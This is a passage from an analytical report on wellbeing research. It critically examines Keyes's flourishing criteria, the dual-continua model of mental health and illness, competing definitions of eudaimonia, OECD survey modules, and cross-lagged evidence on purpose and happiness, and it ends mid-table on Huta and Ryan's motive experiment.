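Keyes modelled his rule on the diagnosis of major depression, which requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of pleasure. Keyes (2010) explains that feeling good is not enough to diagnose mental health, just as feeling sad is not enough to diagnose depression.

Many researchers now use the 14-item Mental Health Continuum–Short Form, which also features in studies of gene expression. Three items cover emotional wellbeing (feeling happy, interested in life and satisfied), six cover Ryff's dimensions and five cover Keyes's social ones. People report how often they had each experience in the past month: never, once or twice, about once a week, two or three times a week, almost every day, or every day. *Prevalence of positive mental health and functioning*, a study of adults with sickle cell disease in Ghana, gives the scoring rule:

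- Flourishing: "almost every day" or "every day" on at least one of the three emotional items and at least six of the other 11.
- Languishing: "never" or "once or twice" on at least one of the three emotional items and at least six of the other 11.
- Moderate mental health: everyone else.

Suppose the hospice director from the start of this report gives these answers:

| Items | Almost every day or every day | About once to three times a week | Never, or once or twice |
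|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional (3) | Interest in life | Satisfaction | Happiness |
| Psychological (6) | Autonomy, growth, positive relations, purpose | Mastery, self-acceptance | – |
| Social (5) | Integration, contribution | Acceptance | Coherence, actualization |

Her interest in life meets the emotional requirement, and her four psychological and two social items give her exactly the six others she needs, so she is flourishing. If she had felt interested in life only two or three times a week, she would have moderate mental health, even though she was functioning just as well. The contented retiree could feel happy and satisfied every day and still have only moderate mental health, because flourishing also requires six of the other 11 items.

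The rule requires less pleasure than Keyes's description of flourishing people as "filled with positive emotion" suggests. The hospice director was happy only once or twice in the month, but she qualified because of her interest in life, which is arguably closer to engagement than to pleasure.

Counting items this way can also classify one person as flourishing but not another with a much higher total score. If "never" scores 0 and "every day" scores 5, a person who answers "almost every day" to one emotional item and six psychological or social items, and "never" to the rest, counts as flourishing with a total of 28 out of 70. Someone who answers "every day" to all 11 psychological and social items but "two or three times a week" to the three emotional ones scores 64 and does not. Such extreme profiles must be rare, but milder reversals are probably common.

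The separate emotional requirement would make most sense if the emotional items measured something distinct. According to *Validation of a Kazakhstani Version of the Mental Health Continuum—Short Form*, three-factor models (emotional, psychological and social) have usually fitted better than one-factor models or two-factor models (hedonic and eudaimonic). But several later studies found that a bifactor model fits better still, and *Validation of the Arab Mental Health Continuum Short Form (AMHC-SF) in Oman* (2026) reports the same result. In *Measuring positive mental health and flourishing in Denmark*, only the general factor was reliable, and the three subscales added little to it. The total score may therefore contain most of the information the rule uses.

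### How many Americans flourish?

Keyes applied an earlier version of the rule to the 3,032 adults in the first MIDUS survey. It used two measures of emotional wellbeing and 11 scales of psychological and social wellbeing. A score in the top third of the sample counted as high. To be classed as flourishing, a person needed high scores on at least one emotional measure and six of the 11 scales. The table compares the resulting categories with major depression in the previous 12 months.

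| | Languishing | Moderate | Flourishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No depression | 12.1% | 56.6% | 17.2% | 85.9% |
| Depression | 4.7% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 14.1% |
| Total | 16.8% | 65.1% | 18.1% | 100% |

Keyes emphasised that fewer than one in five adults were flourishing, but this figure is a poor measure of how well Americans were living. Because the thresholds were relative, about a third of the sample had to score high on each scale. If everyone's wellbeing had doubled, the same people would have been flourishing. The figure does depend on how strongly the scales correlate. About 7% of people would meet the rule if the 13 scales were unrelated, and about 33% if they were perfectly correlated. Keyes acknowledged that using thirds was "somewhat" arbitrary. The short form avoids relative thresholds by asking about frequency, but its cutoffs of "almost every day" and six items out of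 11 are still conventions.

The rate of depression fell as wellbeing rose, from 28% of languishing people to 13% of those with moderate mental health and 5% of those who were flourishing. A later analysis, *Mental Illness and/or Mental Health?* (Keyes, 2005), also divided people into ten-point bands by their total wellbeing score. Excluding the lowest band, which had only 13 people, the rates of depression were 45%, 23%, 15%, 8% and 4% as scores rose. This decline shows no natural boundary where flourishing begins.

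Only 27 people were both depressed and flourishing. If the two were unrelated, there would have been almost three times as many. Even these 27 may not have been both at once, since the interview covered depression over the past year and the mood questions covered only the past 30 days. Someone who was depressed in January and had recovered by October could be counted as both.

*Well-being and ill-being on campus* avoids this problem by comparing wellbeing and depressive symptoms over the same two weeks among 1,581 first-year students in New Zealand. Some students scored high on both, but many more scored low on both, so languishing without distress seems considerably more common than flourishing with it.

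Keyes's strongest claim about languishing is that it can be as harmful as mental illness. The 2005 analysis covered depression, generalised anxiety, panic disorder and alcohol dependence, and found that 9.8% of adults were languishing but had none of these disorders. On nine of 11 measures, they were worse off than people who had a disorder but were not languishing. For example, 64% felt helpless in dealing with life's problems, compared with 34% of the group with a disorder. Only 20% said that knowing what they wanted out of life described them "a lot", compared with 41%.

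These comparisons are not a fair test, because helplessness is close to the opposite of environmental mastery and knowing what one wants is close to purpose. People who languish will therefore do badly on both almost by definition. Results were mixed for the three outcomes that overlap least with the wellbeing scales. More of the languishing people had serious physical limitations (33% against 26%), but only half as many had cut back on work because of their mental health (11% against 22%), and fewer had missed a day of work (8% against 13%).

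### One dimension or two?

Keyes tested the two dimensions by confirmatory factor analysis on 2,997 of the MIDUS participants. He measured mental health by total scores for emotional, psychological and social wellbeing, and mental illness by the number of symptoms of each of the four disorders. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, a model with a single factor scored 0.88, one with two uncorrelated factors 0.91, and one with two correlated factors 0.97. The latent correlation between illness and health was −0.53, so they shared about 28% of their variation.

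This separation is much larger than the one between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing, which had a latent correlation of 0.84 in the same survey. Sample size doesn't explain it, because although a large sample can make two almost identical factors look distinct, −0.53 is too far from −1. The difference in measurement methods may explain part of it. Interviewers asked about symptoms by telephone, while people answered the wellbeing questions on paper, and using different methods tends to weaken correlations.

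Symptom counts also cannot fall below zero, and even languishing people without depression averaged only 0.13 depressive symptoms. The count therefore worked almost like a yes-or-no diagnosis and could not show differences among people who were not depressed. If there really were one dimension, people's positions on it followed a normal curve, and "depressed" meant being in the lowest 14%, even a perfect measure of those positions would correlate with the diagnosis at only −0.64. Correcting for random error would not bring that figure closer to −1, because random error causes none of the shortfall. Keyes's correlation of −0.53 is therefore less surprising on a one-dimensional view than it looks.

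But the floor can't be the whole explanation, because studies with ordinary rating scales have found similar correlations. Chokhani, Lereya and Deighton (2025), in *Incorporating wellbeing into general factor models*, analysed questionnaires from 15,258 Year 7 pupils in English schools, using a method that treats each answer as a step on an underlying continuous scale. Wellbeing correlated at −0.52 with emotional problems and −0.48 with conduct problems, while the two kinds of problem correlated at only 0.44 with each other. If a correlation of about 0.5 in size is low enough to make wellbeing a separate dimension from mental illness, then emotional and conduct problems are also separate dimensions, and mental illness is not a single one.

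Chokhani and colleagues also tested for a general factor. A one-factor model fitted badly (0.758 on an index where 0.90 is acceptable), and a model with three correlated factors for wellbeing, emotional problems and conduct problems fitted acceptably (0.922). A bifactor model fitted better (0.948). Its general factor accounted for 47% of the variation the items shared, which is substantial but leaves room for separate factors.

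As with Ryff's scales, the wording of the questions could have created some of the remaining separation between wellbeing and problems. All seven wellbeing items in the English survey were positive statements, such as "I've been feeling relaxed", and nine of the ten problem items were negative. When Chokhani and colleagues added a factor for negative phrasing, the share of variation in wellbeing scores that was specific to wellbeing fell from 38% to 12%. What remained was associated with slightly *more* difficulty in daily life, which makes it hard to interpret as wellbeing.

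However, nearly every problem item loaded on the phrasing factor, so it may also reflect something real that emotional and conduct problems share, as Chokhani and colleagues point out. Separating this from the effect of phrasing would require negative statements about wellbeing and positive ones about problems. Phrasing is less of a concern in Keyes's MIDUS data, because the scales of psychological and social wellbeing mixed positive and negative statements. It is more of a concern with the short form, which asks only about good experiences.

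Other researchers have found more support for a single dimension. Disabato and colleagues list bifactor studies in which low depression and low distress loaded on the same general factor as happiness and purpose. In one, Böhnke and Croudace concluded that two common questionnaires, one for psychological distress and one for wellbeing, may measure the same thing.

The most direct challenge to the distinction between mental illness and wellbeing comes from a study of people receiving mental health care, for whom it should matter most. In *Health, well-being, and psychopathology in a clinical population* (2018), van Erp Taalman Kip and Hutschemaekers tested the short form in this group. A model with separate factors for illness and wellbeing fitted the data, but the wellbeing factor explained little of the variation. They concluded that if the two factors have to be independent, only one continuum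 remains, with "psychopathology and wellbeing as bipolar opposites".

Chokhani and colleagues reply that Keyes's model does not require mental health and mental illness to be independent, since it has always described them as correlated. They add that severe symptoms may overshadow everything else in a clinical sample. Both points are reasonable, but the second limits the model's usefulness in clinics. In *Positive psychology is better served by a bivariate rather than bipolar conceptualization*, Iasiello, van Agteren and colleagues also defend two dimensions, against an article by Zhao and Tay. They accept that the relationship between health and illness depends on how researchers define and measure each, which seems right. A wellbeing scale full of items about calm and cheerfulness will look like the reverse of a depression scale, unlike one about growth and contribution to society. In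 MIDUS, depressive symptoms correlated at −0.33 with emotional wellbeing, −0.26 with psychological wellbeing and −0.16 with social wellbeing.

A more practical test is whether wellbeing predicts anything that symptoms don't. Chokhani and colleagues tested whether pupils' wellbeing predicted how much difficulty they reported two years later at home, with friends, in lessons and in leisure activities. Pupils with higher wellbeing reported slightly fewer difficulties, even after adjustment for emotional problems, conduct problems and existing difficulties. The standardised coefficient for wellbeing was −0.08, compared with 0.14 for emotional problems.

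### Wellbeing and later disorder

If low wellbeing leads to illness, raising it could prevent illness in people with no symptoms to treat. Keyes, Dhingra and Simoes (2010), in *Change in Level of Positive Mental Health*, looked for evidence of this among 1,723 people who took part in MIDUS in both 1995 and 2005. Only about half of those flourishing in 1995 were still flourishing ten years later. The table shows how many people in each group had depression, generalised anxiety or panic disorder in the year before the second interview. The odds ratios compare each group's odds of disorder with those of people who flourished both times, adjusted for illness in 1995, physical health and demographic differences.

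| Mental health, 1995 to 2005 | People | With a disorder in 2005 | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed flourishing | 201 | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| Improved to flourishing | 236 | 7.1% | 1.6 (0.5–5.0) |
| Flourishing to moderate | 156 | 11.5% | 3.7 (1.2–11.4) |
| Stayed moderate | 743 | 17.1% | 4.4 (1.6–11.9) |
| Languishing to moderate | 132 | 22.5% | 3.4 (1.1–10.1) |
| Declined to languishing | 143 | 31.7% | 8.2 (2.9–23.5) |
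| Stayed languishing | 112 | 39.5% | 6.6 (2.2–19.5) |

Keyes and colleagues concluded that gains in mental health reduce the risk of disorder and losses increase it. The intervals are very wide because the comparison group contained only about five people with a disorder. A more serious problem is that the second measurement of wellbeing came at the end of the period in which they counted disorders. A woman who became depressed in early 2005 and filled in the questionnaire that autumn would appear to have declined in wellbeing and then become ill, even though the illness may have caused the decline. Leaving out everyone who was ill in 1995, as Keyes and colleagues also did, doesn't solve this problem.

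Wellbeing in 1995 is a better predictor because it clearly came before the disorders recorded in 2005. When the table's rows are combined by 1995 wellbeing, about 7% of people who had been flourishing had a disorder in 2005, compared with 17% of those with moderate mental health and 29% of those who had been languishing.

Some of these people were already ill in 1995, and 48% of people with a disorder that year had one again in 2005, compared with 12% of everyone else. In Keyes's 2005 analysis, which also counted alcohol dependence, about 42% of languishing people and 8% of flourishing people had a disorder in 1995. If only earlier illness mattered, about 27% of the languishing group and 15% of the flourishing group would have had a disorder in 2005. Earlier illness could therefore explain nearly all of the high rate among languishing people, but not the low rate among flourishing people.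 This rough calculation suggests that flourishing does predict fewer disorders, though temperament or circumstances could explain both.

*Understanding psychological flourishing across the lifespan* (2026), a review, goes further and calls flourishing a "durable buffer" against later disorder. It cites lower rates of depression and anxiety among people who were flourishing at the start of a study, but this association doesn't establish that flourishing protected them.

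The dual-continua model also bears on whether early symptoms predict later wellbeing. If relieving distress doesn't bring wellbeing, they should predict it only weakly. In *Longitudinal prediction of positive and negative mental health*, Margraf, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that anxiety and depression predicted later depression but not later positive mental health among students in Germany, Russia and China. *Lifestyle choices and mental health*, which also followed German and Chinese students, found that mental health problems did predict later positive mental health. The two analyses adjusted for different variables. Margraf and colleagues included stress and several positive characteristics alongside anxiety and depression. These added variables predicted both outcomes in most cases, so they may have accounted for whatever anxiety and depression would otherwise have predicted.

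## Is eudaimonia a feeling, a way of living or a cause of happiness?

Keyes's rule for flourishing counts both good feelings and good functioning, and does not depend on how one affects the other. Theorists of eudaimonia disagree about how the two are related. Some treat eudaimonia as a feeling, some as a way of living that may or may not feel good, and some as the activities and experiences that make people happy. The choice affects what researchers should ask in a questionnaire. It also affects what would count as evidence, because only the causal view predicts that eudaimonia at one time will be followed by more happiness later.

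### How the definitions multiplied

Martela and Sheldon (2019), in *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being*, found at least 45 ways of measuring eudaimonic wellbeing, which together used 63 different elements. These include autonomy and purpose, but also serenity, volunteering and "clear thinking". A review they cite compared five popular questionnaires and found no element common to all five.

The figure of 63 exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because Martela and Sheldon list near-synonyms separately, such as self-esteem and self-worth, or efficacy and competence. More seriously, some researchers have counted positive emotions, satisfaction with daily life or even subjective wellbeing (SWB) itself as eudaimonic. Any study that does this is bound to find that eudaimonic and hedonic wellbeing are correlated. Depending on the measures, correlations between people's momentary hedonic and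 eudaimonic states have ranged from −0.3 to 0.8.

In 2014, Veronika Huta and Alan Waterman sorted definitions of hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing by what they describe: motives, behaviour, experiences or functioning. In their scheme, each category has a hedonic and a eudaimonic version, so a person can have eudaimonic motives without eudaimonic experiences. Functioning is the least clear category, and Abdallah and Mahoney (2024) point out in *Measuring Eudaimonic Components of Subjective Well-Being* that researchers usually measure it by asking people about their experiences.

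Existing questionnaires often mix these categories. The 42-item version of Ryff's questionnaire includes items that describe an outlook (living one day at a time), behaviour (being influenced by people with strong opinions) and an experience (feeling in charge of one's situation). A high total therefore doesn't show which of these a person has.

### One activity, three accounts

Suppose Nadia and her brother Tom share the care of their father, who has dementia. They do the same tasks for the same number of hours. Nadia has always been good at looking after people and feels most herself when she is doing it. Tom does not feel this way, but he has thought it over, wants his father to be able to stay at home, and does his share willingly.

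In 1984, Waterman defined eudaimonia as "the feelings accompanying behavior in the direction of self-realization", meaning the feelings that come with behaviour that fits a person's true potential. Personal expressiveness, which he later compared with enjoyment, is one such feeling. By this definition, Nadia experiences eudaimonia and Tom doesn't. Her feeling isn't enough on its own, because caring must also fit her potential, and she could be wrong about whether it does. The definition also leaves open what a person's potential is. Abdallah and Mahoney observe that one person's might lie in helping others and another's in making as much money as possible.

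Richard Ryan, Veronika Huta and Edward Deci (2008) instead defined eudaimonia as a way of living "focused on what is intrinsically worthwhile to human beings". People who live this way pursue intrinsic goals, such as personal growth and close relationships, for their own sake. They also act autonomously, meaning willingly rather than under pressure, and with awareness of what they are doing and why. Tom meets all these conditions, and he would still meet them during a miserable month. If he looked after his father only to avoid his relatives' disapproval, he would not be acting autonomously, although his father would receive the same care.

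Martela and Sheldon, who work in the same tradition as Ryan and Deci, separate "doing well" from "feeling well" and arrange the parts in a causal sequence. Eudaimonic motives and activities are forms of doing well. They lead to the satisfaction of three psychological needs, which in turn raises SWB. The needs come from *self-determination theory*, Deci and Ryan's theory of motivation:

- Autonomy: feeling that one's actions are one's own. A person can depend on others, or follow a tradition, and still have autonomy in this sense.
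- Competence: feeling capable and effective.
- Relatedness: having relationships in which both people care about each other.

Need satisfaction is an experience, so it belongs to feeling well, but unlike subjective wellbeing (SWB) it has what Martela and Sheldon call "psychosocial content". We can learn something about Tom's relationships from his answer to a question about relatedness, whereas his answer to a question about life satisfaction doesn't show why he is satisfied.

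On this account, Tom's SWB depends on how the caring goes. His autonomy is secure, and he may grow closer to his father. But as the dementia advances, he may feel less competent and lose touch with his friends. His SWB would then probably fall, even though his motives hadn't changed. Martela and Sheldon could still call his caring eudaimonic, because they require a motive or activity to raise SWB consistently, but not every time.

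### What counts as a need, and what counts as eudaimonic

Martela and Sheldon propose four tests for deciding which needs belong on the list. Satisfying a need should directly improve people's mood, and frustrating the need should directly worsen it. Satisfying it over a long period should benefit their health, growth and adaptation. The need should explain why various activities and circumstances are good for people. It should also meet these three tests across cultures. They cite a Gallup survey of 155 countries in which indicators of the three needs predicted SWB about equally well in different regions.

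They keep the list open, with safety and beneficence (the feeling of having a good effect on others) as possible additions, but report that meaning and self-actualization have been tested and have not qualified. This is striking for a theory of eudaimonia, since most other theories include meaning and Ryff based her model partly on Maslow's account of self-actualization.

These tests are stricter than anything Seligman offered for PERMA, but the model has a similar weakness. Martela and Sheldon count motives and activities as eudaimonic if research shows that they consistently raise SWB. The claim that eudaimonic living makes people happier is then true by definition, and research can only discover which activities qualify. If research showed that caring for a parent with dementia usually made people unhappier, Tom's caring would not count as eudaimonic unless someone supplied what Martela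 and Sheldon call "a strong argument" for an exception. They also allow other criteria, such as health and creativity, which makes the definition less circular but also less clear.

A hedonist could accept the whole model, because it makes eudaimonia valuable mainly as a source of happiness, but philosophers closer to Aristotle would not. Martela and Sheldon describe an "objectivist" school, which holds that certain qualities make a life good whether or not they bring pleasant feelings. For an objectivist, a finding that carers are unhappy would show that a good life can be hard, and Tom's caring could still be just as admirable.

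### What the OECD proposed and what it adopted

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on statistics, has to turn these ideas into survey questions. It uses "subjective well-being" more broadly than Diener did, to cover people's evaluations of their lives, their feelings and eudaimonia. In 2013, it recommended measuring all three but acknowledged that eudaimonia was the least developed.

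Abdallah and Mahoney wrote their working paper to help revise that advice. They define eudaimonia as ways of thinking and behaving that typically promote a person's own long-term wellbeing and the wellbeing of others. *Eudaimonic feelings* are the universally desirable experiences that go with eudaimonia. They count only the feelings as part of subjective wellbeing. For example, trying to master difficult skills would be part of eudaimonia, and a sense of competence would be a eudaimonic feeling. Someone can try to master difficult skills without feeling competent, as Tom might.

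Abdallah and Mahoney separate eudaimonia from happiness more sharply than Martela and Sheldon do, because they include other people's wellbeing in eudaimonia. They take an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, who imagines a wealthy slaveholder in the American South. The slaveholder may well have been happy, but he was not living well, because his way of life harmed others. For the same reason, Abdallah and Mahoney would not count the pleasure of having power over someone as a eudaimonic feeling. This rule would be hard to apply in a survey, however, since a slaveholder could sincerely report a strong sense of purpose.

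The working paper proposed measuring 12 elements, four of them as a core set, but the updated guidelines adopted much less. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) defines eudaimonia as "a feeling that one is living well". This definition drops the distinction between eudaimonia and eudaimonic feelings and doesn't mention other people. In the core module's one eudaimonic question, kept from 2013, people rate from 0 to 10 how worthwhile they feel the things they do in life are. A longer module adds one question each on autonomy, accomplishment, self-esteem and personal growth. The slaveholder could score 10 on every question and, by the 2025 definition, count as high in eudaimonia.

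The OECD (2025) kept the old question partly because seven member countries already asked it regularly and new wording would interrupt their records. It also argues that worth, meaning and purpose appear in almost every leading theory. Self-determination theory is the main exception, so the core module's one question on eudaimonia measures none of Martela and Sheldon's three needs.

The OECD left relatedness out of both modules because it is preparing separate guidelines on social connections. It says it is unclear whether good relationships are part of subjective wellbeing or a cause of it. The same doubt applies to autonomy and accomplishment, which the OECD kept. A theory that classified every element as either a part or a cause of wellbeing would need causal evidence.

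### Does eudaimonic wellbeing come before happiness?

Martela and Sheldon cite four studies that followed people over three waves as direct support for their sequence, but only one measured SWB. It found that need satisfaction accounted for the link between materialism and SWB. The other three measured engagement at school, engagement in sport and binge eating. An experiment by Sheldon and Filak is more persuasive. They taught people a game and independently varied how far the instruction supported autonomy, competence and relatedness. Support for each need improved people's mood, motivation and performance. This shows that need support can make people feel better during a game, but not that it makes them happier over years.

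For evidence over longer periods, Martela and Sheldon rely on two studies by Joshanloo, both of which used Ryff's measure of psychological wellbeing (PWB). The studies address whether people with more eudaimonic wellbeing later become happier. They don't quite test Martela and Sheldon's model, because Ryff's items mix motives, experiences of need satisfaction and, for self-acceptance, some good feeling.

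In *Investigating the Relationships Between Subjective Well-Being and Psychological Well-Being Over Two Decades*, Joshanloo analysed data from 2,731 Americans who took part in all three waves of MIDUS, about ten years apart. He used a *cross-lagged panel model*, which predicts each variable from earlier scores on both. A coefficient of 0.37 from PWB to later SWB would mean that, among people who started with the same SWB, those who started one standard deviation higher in PWB are expected to be 0.37 standard deviations higher in SWB at the end.

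The MIDUS participants answered only the 18-item version of Ryff's questionnaire in the first wave, so Joshanloo repeated the analysis on the last two waves with the more reliable 42-item version. In *Longitudinal associations between subjective and psychological well-being in Japan*, he applied the same method to 657 Japanese adults surveyed in 2008 and 2012.

| Sample and version | Period (approximate for MIDUS) | PWB to later SWB | SWB to later PWB |
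|---|---|---|---|
| MIDUS, 18 items | 1995 to 2005 | 0.37 | Not significant |
| MIDUS, 18 items | 2005 to 2014 | Not significant | 0.12 |
| MIDUS, 18 items | 1995 to 2014 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| MIDUS, 42 items | 2005 to 2014 | 0.16 | Not significant |
| Japan, 42 items | 2008 to 2012 | 0.11 | Not significant |

Joshanloo concluded that PWB "unequivocally" predicted increases in SWB, while the effects of SWB on PWB were inconsistent. The table mostly supports him, but "unequivocally" is too strong. In the 18-item analysis, PWB in 2005 did not predict SWB in 2014 once the model included the 1995 scores, whereas SWB in 2005 did predict PWB. The Japanese effect is small (95% interval 0.000 to 0.213), and Joshanloo didn't report a test of whether this effect differed from the one in the other direction.

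Joshanloo suggests that the coefficient is negative because intense or prolonged happiness may interfere with developing skills. But his estimates imply that people who were happier in 1995 also had higher PWB in 2014, with a correlation of about 0.54. The coefficient becomes negative only when the model holds 1995 PWB constant, and PWB and SWB correlated at 0.85 that year. The model therefore compares people who were unusually happy for their level of PWB with people who were unusually unhappy for theirs. Baumeister and colleagues' partial correlations between happiness and meaning are hard to interpret for the same reason. The negative effect did not reappear in the 42-item analysis, although that covered only ten years.

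### When stable differences look like effects

A cross-lagged model can find an effect where none exists. Suppose everyone has a fixed usual level of purpose and a fixed usual level of happiness, and each year's scores depart from these only through passing ups and downs. Purpose never affects happiness or the reverse, but people whose usual level of one is high tend to have a high usual level of the other. Let purpose scores from different years correlate at 0.8 and happiness scores at 0.5. Let purpose and happiness correlate at 0.5, whether the scores come from the same year or different years. The model then gives:

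purpose to later happiness = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

happiness to later purpose = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.13

A single happiness score is a poor guide to someone's usual happiness, so adding their purpose score helps predict their later happiness. This makes purpose seem to raise happiness. A single purpose score is a better guide to usual purpose, so adding a happiness score does less to improve predictions of later purpose. The steadier variable will therefore look like the stronger cause, even if neither affects the other.

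The MIDUS estimates fit this explanation well. They imply that people's PWB in 1995 correlated about as strongly with their PWB 20 years later (0.70) as ten years later (0.71). If people had simply drifted away from their earlier scores, the 20-year correlation should have been closer to 0.5. PWB was also slightly steadier than SWB, whose scores in 1995 and 2005 correlated at about 0.64.

If people's usual levels are fixed, early PWB should also correlate with later SWB exactly as strongly as early SWB does with later PWB. The estimates imply that these two correlations were nearly equal between 1995 and 2005, at 0.65 and 0.60. If both had been 0.63, the model would still have produced an effect of about 0.3 from PWB to SWB and only about 0.1 in the other direction. Most of the apparent advantage of PWB in the first decade could therefore come from stable differences between people. In Japan,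 PWB and SWB were about equally steady over four years, so this explanation of the asymmetry is less convincing there, but the effect is also smaller.

A *random-intercept* cross-lagged model deals with the problem by estimating each person's usual levels and analysing departures from them. Anna and Ben from the earlier example usually rated their purpose at 8 and 4. An ordinary model would mix this difference between them with the changes in each person over time. With a random-intercept model, researchers can test whether Anna is more satisfied than usual some time after her purpose rises to 9, and whether Ben is more satisfied than usual some time after his rises to 5. The model needs at least three waves of data, so Joshanloo could not have used it on the Japanese data.

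Gudmundsdottir, Pfund and colleagues (2024), in *Reciprocal associations between sense of purpose and subjective well-being in old age*, used both kinds of model on 8,980 participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, with three measurements over eight years. Across the models, purpose predicted changes in life satisfaction, positive affect, negative affect and depression, generally more strongly than these predicted changes in purpose. Within a person, however, a rise in purpose predicted later rises in life satisfaction and positive affect, but not later falls in negative affect or depression.

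This is better evidence than Joshanloo's that purpose comes first, but it covers only part of SWB. It also concerns only purpose, which is not one of the three needs, so it supports a causal view of eudaimonia but not Martela and Sheldon's version in particular. Even within one person, a third factor could produce the sequence. A woman whose eyesight is failing might first give up volunteering and lose her sense of purpose, then later become less satisfied as she finds it harder to read or see friends. Gudmundsdottir and colleagues also found that purpose and SWB tended to change together over the same period. Some of that joint change may reflect effects that take days or weeks, and surveys years apart cannot show which change came first.

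### Does feeling good make life seem meaningful?

Barbara Fredrickson's *broaden-and-build* theory gives a reason to expect effects in the opposite direction too. It holds that positive emotions make people more open to new ideas, actions and relationships, and so help them build lasting psychological resources. She counts eudaimonia among these resources. Joshanloo takes his results as evidence against this, since SWB did not reliably predict later PWB. However, a cross-lagged model that exaggerates the effect of the steadier variable will tend to make the other variable's effect look small by comparison.

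The evidence for an effect of mood is better over short periods, because it includes laboratory studies, cited by Disabato and colleagues, in which feeling good made life seem more meaningful. Everyday mood could therefore help explain why the correlation between PWB and SWB in MIDUS was 0.85 when people answered both sets of questions in 1995 but only about 0.6 when the answers were ten years apart. A cheerful mood could raise both scores in the same wave, but it would have passed by the next one.

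How much this matters depends on what eudaimonia is. If it is a feeling, someone whose life seems more worthwhile on a good day may really have more of it that day. If it is a way of living, a good night's sleep and sunshine have not made Tom's life more eudaimonic, and his higher rating is an error. Researchers can't tell from the OECD's question about worthwhile activities whether people are living differently or only feel differently about their lives. They would need an experiment that raises people's mood and then records both their ratings and their behaviour, such as whether they take on harder tasks or spend more time helping others. Fredrickson's theory predicts that over time people's behaviour would change too.

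## What follows from pursuing pleasure or growth?

Researchers can separate how people live from how they feel by asking what they hope to get from their activities. A woman who practises the piano to become a better player has a eudaimonic motive, even on an evening when she plays badly and goes to bed frustrated. Because researchers measure motive and mood separately, they can test whether people with eudaimonic motives end up feeling better or worse.

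### A scale for motives

The best-known instrument is the Hedonic and Eudaimonic Motives for Activities scale, which *Pursuing Pleasure or Virtue* (Huta and Ryan, 2009) used in four studies. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they approach their activities with each of nine intentions, "whether or not you actually achieve your aim". The five hedonic intentions are to seek enjoyment, pleasure, fun and relaxation, and "to take it easy". The four eudaimonic ones are to pursue excellence or a personal ideal, to use the best in oneself, to learn or develop a skill, and to do what one believes in. The scale leaves out motives such as fame, status and wealth, which *From Motives to Optimal Functioning* (Subasi, 2024) treats as a third, extrinsic group.

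One activity can serve both hedonic and eudaimonic motives. Huta found that people often rated playing an instrument, making art and playing a sport high on both. Suppose a pianist rates enjoyment, pleasure and fun at 6 each, relaxation at 2 and taking it easy at 1, and averages 6 on the eudaimonic items. Her hedonic score is (6 + 6 + 6 + 2 + 1) / 5, or 4.2. This score is middling even though she is seeking a good deal of pleasure, because she is seeking almost no comfort.

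In *Measuring hedonia and eudaimonia as motives for activities*, Bujacz, Vittersø and colleagues (2014) tested a scale of these motives on 386 Polish and 429 North American young adults. A model with separate factors for pleasure, comfort and eudaimonic motives fitted best in both countries. Comfort and eudaimonic motives were only weakly correlated, at 0.09 in North America and 0.18 in Poland. In North America, pleasure had similar latent correlations with eudaimonic motives (0.54) and comfort (0.46), whereas in Poland it correlated much more strongly with comfort (0.82) than with eudaimonic motives (0.29).

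Bujacz and colleagues left the "enjoyment" item out of the comparison between the two countries because the Polish word can suggest reaching a goal. People in each country also used the rating scale differently, so the averages can't show in which country people seek more pleasure.

### From person to person and from moment to moment

In their first two studies, Huta and Ryan asked 300 and then 321 American undergraduates about their typical motives and wellbeing. In the third, 102 students carried pagers that went off seven times a day for a week, and each time they reported what they were doing, why, and how they felt. The fourth study was an experiment that also included nightly reports. Besides mood, meaning and life satisfaction, Huta and Ryan measured vitality (feeling energetic and alive), carefreeness, and "elevating experience", which covers awe, inspiration and a sense of connection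 with something greater.

The table shows how each motive correlated with these outcomes. The columns for differences between people give the lowest and highest correlations from the four studies. The columns for changes within a person give the correlation from the pager study first, then the one from the nightly reports.

| Outcome | Eudaimonic motives, between people | Hedonic motives, between people | Eudaimonic motives, within a person | Hedonic motives, within a person |
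|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect | 0.23 to 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.51 | −0.04, 0.11 | 0.69, 0.62 |
| Negative affect | −0.14 to 0.18 | −0.32 to 0.03 | 0.08, 0.03 | −0.33, −0.35 |
| Carefreeness | −0.02 to 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.37 | −0.19, 0.06 | 0.58, 0.59 |
| Meaning | 0.19 to 0.58 | 0.17 to 0.32 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.01, 0.13 |
| Elevating experience | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.19, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.27 |
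| Vitality | 0.25 to 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.32 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.29, 0.42 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.31 | – | – |

The contrast between seeking pleasure and seeking growth is much sharper within a person than between people. At a given moment, seeking pleasure went with good mood and seeking growth went with meaning, with almost no overlap. But students who generally sought growth were also somewhat more cheerful, and those who generally sought pleasure found somewhat more meaning. In the pager study, the two motives correlated at 0.46 between people and −0.28 within a person, so students who sought more of one overall tended to seek more of the other too, but when they sought more of one at a given moment, they tended to seek less of the other.

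The correlation of 0.69 between seeking pleasure and feeling good is partly a product of how the two were measured. "Seeking fun" is one of the motives and "enjoyment/fun" is one of the feelings, and the students rated both during the activity. Someone enjoying a card game will readily say she was looking for fun, even if she joined only to be polite. The correlation is therefore weak evidence against the old worry that trying to enjoy oneself spoils the enjoyment, a worry that Huta and Ryan note has some experimental support.

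### Ten days of added pleasure or growth

The fourth study provides stronger evidence about causes because Huta and Ryan assigned students to groups at random. They asked 59 undergraduates to add at least one hedonic activity to each day for ten days, and 54 others to add at least one eudaimonic activity. The students read definitions and examples, then chose their own activities, which took a median of 90 minutes. Students in the hedonic group commonly slept more, socialised, listened to music, watched television or ate sweets. Those in the eudaimonic group helped or cheered up others, studied extra hard, exercised, forgave someone or tidied their rooms.

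The students reported their wellbeing before the programme, the day after it ended and three months later. The second report covered the previous week, so the "immediate" results describe how they felt while they were still adding activities. The table shows the significant changes from the starting level.

| Outcome | Hedonic group, immediate | Eudaimonic group, immediate | Hedonic group, three months | Eudaimonic group, three months |
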